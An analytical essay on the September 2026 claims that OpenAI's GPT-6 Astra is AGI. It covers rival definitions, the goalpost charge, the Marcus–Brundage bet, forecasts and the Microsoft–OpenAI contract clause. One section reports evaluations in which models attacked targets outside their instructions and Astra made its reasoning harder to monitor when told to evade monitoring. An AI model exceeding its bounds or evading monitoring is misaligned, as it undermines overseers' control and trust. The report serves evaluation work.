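In September 2026 two leading figures in the AI industry said, three days apart, that AGI had arrived. Both were talking about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had just come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Several researchers disagreed, which revived the old complaint that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it.

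### Two declarations without a criterion

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Asked at a press briefing whether the model might mark the arrival of AGI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied, "I think it might be about this model", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

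Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on social media that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) points out in *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) that this sentence stood between two others about Nvidia's products. One said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, and the other that 400,000 more processors were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. The first had cited the popularity of AI agents.

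Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. It could still be true, but that interest makes their reasons important, and they gave few. A week later, the AGI Society, which has its own journal and conference on the subject, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

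ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not call the model AGI. It explained that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, so they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, responded to Brockman on the day of the release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance. He was particularly pleased by its symbolic notes on the games, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed symbolic models of the world. But he said that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and that success on ARC-AGI did not prove AGI, despite the test's name. He also complained that outsiders knew little about how the system worked, and called his whole response very tentative.

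### What AGI is supposed to mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects definitions from companies and researchers. The table lists some of these definitions, along with ARC Prize's, and what a test would have to establish for each.

| Source | Definition | What a test would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | How much paid work the system does better than people |
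| Google DeepMind | At least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | Which tasks count, and which humans to compare |
| Microsoft | Often seen as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks | Performance on everything people do |
| ARC Prize | Able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Speed of learning across all human skills |
| Ben Mann, Anthropic (for "transformative AI") | AI agents that employers would hire, without knowing they were AI, for half of all jobs weighted by pay | Hiring decisions across the economy |

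A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, it might outperform people at most paid work because it had been trained heavily on each job, but still learn new skills slowly. The definitions also leave open whether the comparison is with an average person, a trained one or the best in the world.

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. He describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate.

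OpenAI did not show that Astra met the definition in its own charter. The tests closest to paid work are those in which a model operates software. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. These scores were well above those of OpenAI's previous model, but the company gave no human scores, so the results can't show that Astra outperforms people. The tests also cover only a sample of the work done on computers.

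The published scores also don't show why the AGI threshold should fall at Astra. In OpenAI's own comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on an index that combines many tests, and by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. Astra leads on many other tests. Anyone who considers Astra AGI because of its broad performance needs a reason not to consider Fable 5.1 AGI too.

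### Tests of Astra and tests of other models

The AGI Society compared the evidence about Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years for general intelligence. It found no generally accepted one. The proposals range from Turing's imitation game to tests for robots, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Some of the evidence that people might cite in Astra's favour comes from other models:

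| Test or achievement | System that was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Astra | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Astra | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Astra | 57.2% |
| Imitation game | Earlier GPT models | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed short versions |
| Lovelace Test, which asks for a creation that the designers can't explain | Earlier GPT models | The society cites only earlier evidence |
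| Finding the Navier–Stokes proof | A more capable internal OpenAI model | Proved |
| Translating that proof into Lean | Astra | Done |

A newer model won't necessarily pass every test an older one passed. GPT-4.5 passed the imitation game with a persona prompt and failed without one. Astra might well pass too, but GPT-4.5's result doesn't establish that. Combining the best results of several systems also doesn't show that any one of them is general.

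In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says that ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to adapt to new problems, which is only part of human intelligence. He suggests that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

### The goalpost charge, premise by premise

To accuse someone of moving the goalposts is to accuse them of bad faith, or at least of inconsistency. The charge needs four premises:

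1. A critic named a test as sufficient evidence of some ability.
2. A system passed that test.
3. The critic still denies that the system has the ability.
4. Nothing except the pass explains the critic's change of mind.

Here is how some of the people accused, or open to the accusation, fare on each:

| Critic | Named the test as sufficient | System passed | Denies the conclusion | Another explanation |
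|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, on chess | Yes, in 1979 | Yes, in 1997 | Yes, since 1996 | Chess programs played well without general intelligence |
| Designers of the Winograd schemas | Yes, for common sense | Yes, by 2019 or 2020 | Yes, in 2022 | Controls exposed clues in the questions |
| ARC Prize, on ARC-AGI-3 | No | Yes, in 2026 | Yes | It needs none, having made no such promise |
| Marcus, on his ten tasks | Yes, as strong evidence, in 2024 | No | Yes | The tasks are not done |

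The first three premises hold for Hofstadter and the Winograd designers, but the fourth does not. Both had seen a system pass without the ability the test was supposed to require, or with help from something else.

The first premise is false for ARC Prize, because it warned about perfect scores at launch. The second is false for Marcus, at least for the criteria he had committed to in writing. He had also changed his list once, but the change made it easier for AI to meet. The 2024 version left out physical tasks from his earlier proposals, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

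It is easier to accuse a group than an individual of moving the goalposts. Musser writes that the field used to redefine the boundary between human and machine with every advance. But if one researcher says that go requires intelligence and another, who never believed it, is unimpressed when a program wins, neither has moved the goalposts, because neither has held both positions.

A weaker version of the charge is harder to rebut. Many sceptics treated failure as evidence against general ability, though they never promised that a pass would convince them. They pointed to something models couldn't do, then stopped mentioning it when models learned to do it. This is inconsistent under probability theory, because if a failure would have lowered someone's estimate that a system has general ability, a pass has to raise it.

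A pass need not raise the estimate by the same amount that a failure lowers it. Suppose a critic initially puts the chance that a model has general ability at 20%. The critic thinks a model with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time, and one without it 30% of the time. The estimate should fall to about 3% after a failure and rise to about 43% after a pass. This critic can consistently call a failure nearly decisive and a pass inconclusive, but can't call the pass irrelevant. Marcus and ARC Prize both met this standard in September, since both said that Astra had made real progress.

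Companies can also move the goalposts, by making AGI easier to claim. OpenAI's charter set a demanding condition, that AI should outperform people at most economically valuable work. When Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in 2026, he described AGI as a spiritual concept and didn't argue that Astra met this condition. Musser suggests that the leading laboratories have been trying to collapse the distinction that the field once kept redrawing. The same four premises apply here, except that the company made the promise instead of the critic.

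### The case for judging by capability alone

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, recommends judging systems by their capabilities, not their processes. If AGI depended only on what a system can do, much of the evidence about shortcuts and hidden calculations would be irrelevant. As Fletcher and Khan summarise the paper's scheme, it grades systems on how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks, and treats AGI as a path with no single endpoint.

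There are good reasons for this approach. A condition about process might exclude a system that could do everything people wanted from AGI. An employer who can replace a department with software, or a bank whose defences a model can break, faces the same consequences however the system works. And since researchers don't fully understand how people think, they can't say with much confidence which processes intelligence requires.

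In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks went further, arguing in a comment in *Nature* that human-level intelligence had already arrived. The most persuasive support for this kind of view is how people judge one another. They decide that a colleague understands the accounts by listening to her explanations and looking at her work, without examining her neurons. Turing made this point in 1950, writing that people politely assume that everyone thinks, although they can observe only their own thinking. Requiring more evidence for machines looks like a double standard.

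The reply is that people know a lot about other people besides how they behave. A colleague has roughly the same kind of brain and education as everyone else in the office, so a few good answers are a reliable sign of what else the colleague can do. That may not hold for a model, as Mancoridis and colleagues argued about exams. The standard is the same for both, because people also withdraw their judgement of a human candidate when they learn something about the process, for instance that the candidate had seen the questions beforehand.

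Other researchers object that today's systems are missing something. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers quoted by Musser, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to consume the whole internet or use vast computing power for simple questions. Ben Goertzel, another of those researchers, had been using Astra and found that it was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. An evaluator could test Bach's objection about learning by measuring how much data a system needs, so the objection is compatible with judging by capability, as long as efficient learning counts as a capability. Goertzel's objection is harder to assess because he doesn't say what would count as a spark. His comparison is also demanding, since an AI that could do everything he does would already be remarkable.

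Both sides can agree that the definition of AGI need not include process, and that a capability includes what a system would do on tasks nobody has tried, as well as the tasks it has completed. Fletcher and Khan point out that *Levels of AGI* leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them. Any sample will be small compared with everything people can do, and evidence about the process is one way to judge how far the results extend to other tasks.

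### When the process matters

Only some claims require knowing the process. The recordings are enough to show that Astra finished the games in ARC-AGI-3, just as Lean's check is enough to establish a theorem.

Test scores are a weaker guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar cases. Vafa's taxi models nearly always produced valid routes, yet two of the three usually failed after a single detour. Astra's score could come from a general method for understanding new environments, or from one that works mainly in small worlds where the same action always has the same effect. Marcus says he is less confident about what Astra can and can't do without knowing what is "under the hood". Examining the network could reduce that uncertainty, but so could harder and more varied tests. Knowing how a model works matters most where nobody can test every important case in advance.

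Conduct is one of those areas. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack targets outside their instructions when a cybersecurity task was difficult or impossible. The results put two of its models in the opposite order from Järviniemi and colleagues' malicious-code exercise:

| Share of runs in which the model went out of bounds | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | 48% | 0% |
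| Järviniemi and colleagues' test | 7% | 32% |

The tasks and conditions differed, so neither result refutes the other. Astra usually recognised that the results in the second exercise were fabricated, which may have made it less careful. But someone who saw only OpenAI's test would conclude that Astra could be trusted to stay within bounds. To predict which result resembles ordinary use, an evaluator would want to know why the model held back in one test and went ahead in the other.

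OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of Astra, the model that prompted the AGI declarations, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when evaluators told it to evade monitoring. The company thinks this is because Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still struggled to hide the reasoning that complex tasks need.

The process also matters to whether a model understands, a question that test scores can't settle for anyone who accepts Block's argument about the lookup machine. A capability-based definition of AGI makes no claim about understanding. Someone who uses it could consistently say that Astra, or a later model, is AGI and that nobody knows whether it understands anything, but couldn't cite the arrival of AGI as proof that machines understand.

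### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

One way to prevent arguments about goalposts is to write the conditions down first. On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Both agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

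| Task, in brief | Level | Wording that judges will have to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | ordinary adult | "know when to laugh" |
| Do the same for a new novel | ordinary adult | going beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | ordinary adult | "engaging" |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | ordinary adult | "almost any" |
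| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | expert | "cogent, persuasive" |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | expert | "reliably" |
| Write books | best in the world | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| Write screenplays | best in the world | "Oscar-caliber" |
| Make scientific discoveries | best in the world | "Nobel-caliber" |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | best in the world | which proofs |

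The bet is still open. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. He may be judging some of them too strictly. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are at least relevant to the video game task, although "almost any new video game" covers much more than short, turn-based puzzles. Its translation of the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean is relevant to the last task, but the proof came from another OpenAI model rather than the mathematical literature.

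Judges could reasonably disagree about whether the same proof counts as a great scientific discovery. The terms require little or no human involvement, but OpenAI's staff chose the problems and redirected the agents. The suggested budget for each task is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, but OpenAI's executives put the cost of the proof in the millions.

The judges have broad discretion. They must also decide whether a task is technically feasible, even if no company has attempted it. This rule is fair to Brundage, because nobody may care to build a system that writes obituaries, but the outcome may depend on the judges' opinion about a system that hasn't been built.

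Marcus and Brundage have already amended two of the tasks. They explained that the biographies and obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After a mathematician raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that use results already in software libraries, or results that can be traced back to those libraries with a little extra reading. A system would pass by converting all 20 papers correctly. This standard is precise but harsh, because a system that converts 95% of such papers correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

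The "bug-free" standard is a worse problem because testing can't show that a program has no bugs left. Few 10,000-line programs written by people would meet it.

A system that matched ordinary adults and experts on every task would complete only six and fail, because the pass mark is eight. To pass, it would need to complete at least two of the four tasks that Marcus and Brundage place at the limits of the most proficient humans. No individual person could do that, so failing the test is poor evidence that a system lacks human-like general intelligence. Passing would be much more informative, and the bet is well designed as a sufficient condition for generality.

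### Forecasting questions with written terms

Forecasting sites turn such tasks into questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early group of 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. The two forecasts are consistent because the bet has an earlier deadline and requires many more tasks. Both predate much of the progress of 2026, so they are better evidence of what people expected than of how likely each outcome is now.

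Small changes in wording can produce quite different tests. A question on the prediction market Manifold also asks about converting mathematical proofs, and it requires success on at least 75% of those published in 2029 in the mathematics categories of the preprint server arXiv. A system that succeeded 80% of the time would meet that mark, but it would have about a 1% chance of converting 20 papers out of 20. But Manifold's question covers all of those proofs, including ones that rely on results missing from the libraries. Another Manifold question asks only for "reasonably" bug-free code, which is possible to achieve, but someone has to decide what is reasonable.

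A precise criterion can also test for the wrong thing. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of old forecasts, lists programmer Victor Taelin's offer to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The review scored the forecast false. His definition is unusually easy to apply, but a later system that proved theorems that well would count as AGI even if it could do nothing else.

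Deadlines also distort forecast scores. One forecast gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI "o-series" model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The same review scores it as false. A different OpenAI model solved one in September 2026. The score is correct on the forecast's written terms, but it doesn't show that the forecaster was much closer than someone who thought AI was decades away from such a result.

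By contrast, the review could only call Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 "mostly false". It attributed this to current models being far better than people at some things and worse at others. "Smarter" had no agreed meaning against which to score the forecast.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

Large sums of money depended on the best-known criterion. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreements made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most valuable work, but gave no method for deciding when a system did so. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents that reportedly used a different threshold, $100 billion in profits. Profit is easy to measure, but a company could earn that much from narrow products,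 and a system with every human ability might earn nothing if nobody sold it.

According to Huxiu, the companies then replaced the clause in stages. Under an agreement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had achieved AGI, because an independent panel of experts had to confirm it. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the procedure for confirming it had not changed.

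Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now lasts until 2032, and the revenue payments until 2030, whatever progress OpenAI makes, so these terms no longer depend on anyone's judgement about AGI.

The clause's central phrase was too vague to apply, and both parties had a financial reason to interpret it in their own favour. An early finding of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, while a late one would have prolonged them. A panel could only partly fix these two problems. Using dates avoids both, but dates don't measure anything about AI.

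Brockman's remarks in September therefore had much smaller consequences than they would have had a year earlier. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have required evidence that could persuade a panel. By the time of Astra's release, he could say "I do think we're there" without triggering any payment.

### Critics who accept no test

Defenders of AI fairly object that no result would satisfy some critics. A statement about what machines can do should rule out some possible observations. If someone says that a system lacks general intelligence but can't describe anything it could do to change their mind, no experiment can test the statement. It may express a definition or an attitude, but it isn't an empirical claim.

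Walsh's scepticism loosely passes this test. He told *Information Age* that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. One good example would prove him right, but he didn't say how long people would have to search without finding one to prove him wrong.

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney takes a position that is harder to test. She doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition or measurement to judge it against. But the lack of a definition counts equally against saying that Astra is AGI and saying that it isn't. Her argument supports refusing to answer until someone specifies the question, including which humans Astra is compared with, on which tasks and with which tools.

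In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) reject the term "AGI" as a vague label that serves the people raising money for it. No benchmark could refute this criticism, because it is about how companies use a word. It isn't evidence that models are weak either, since it doesn't address what any model can or can't do.

The objection applies equally to the declarations. Huang named no observation that would have shown AGI had not arrived, and Brockman left the definition to his customers. Marcus, who disagreed with both, had put his conditions in writing 20 months earlier, with a deadline and a panel of judges. He and Brundage have each promised to pay their share to charity whoever wins the bet, so the result decides only who chooses the charities.
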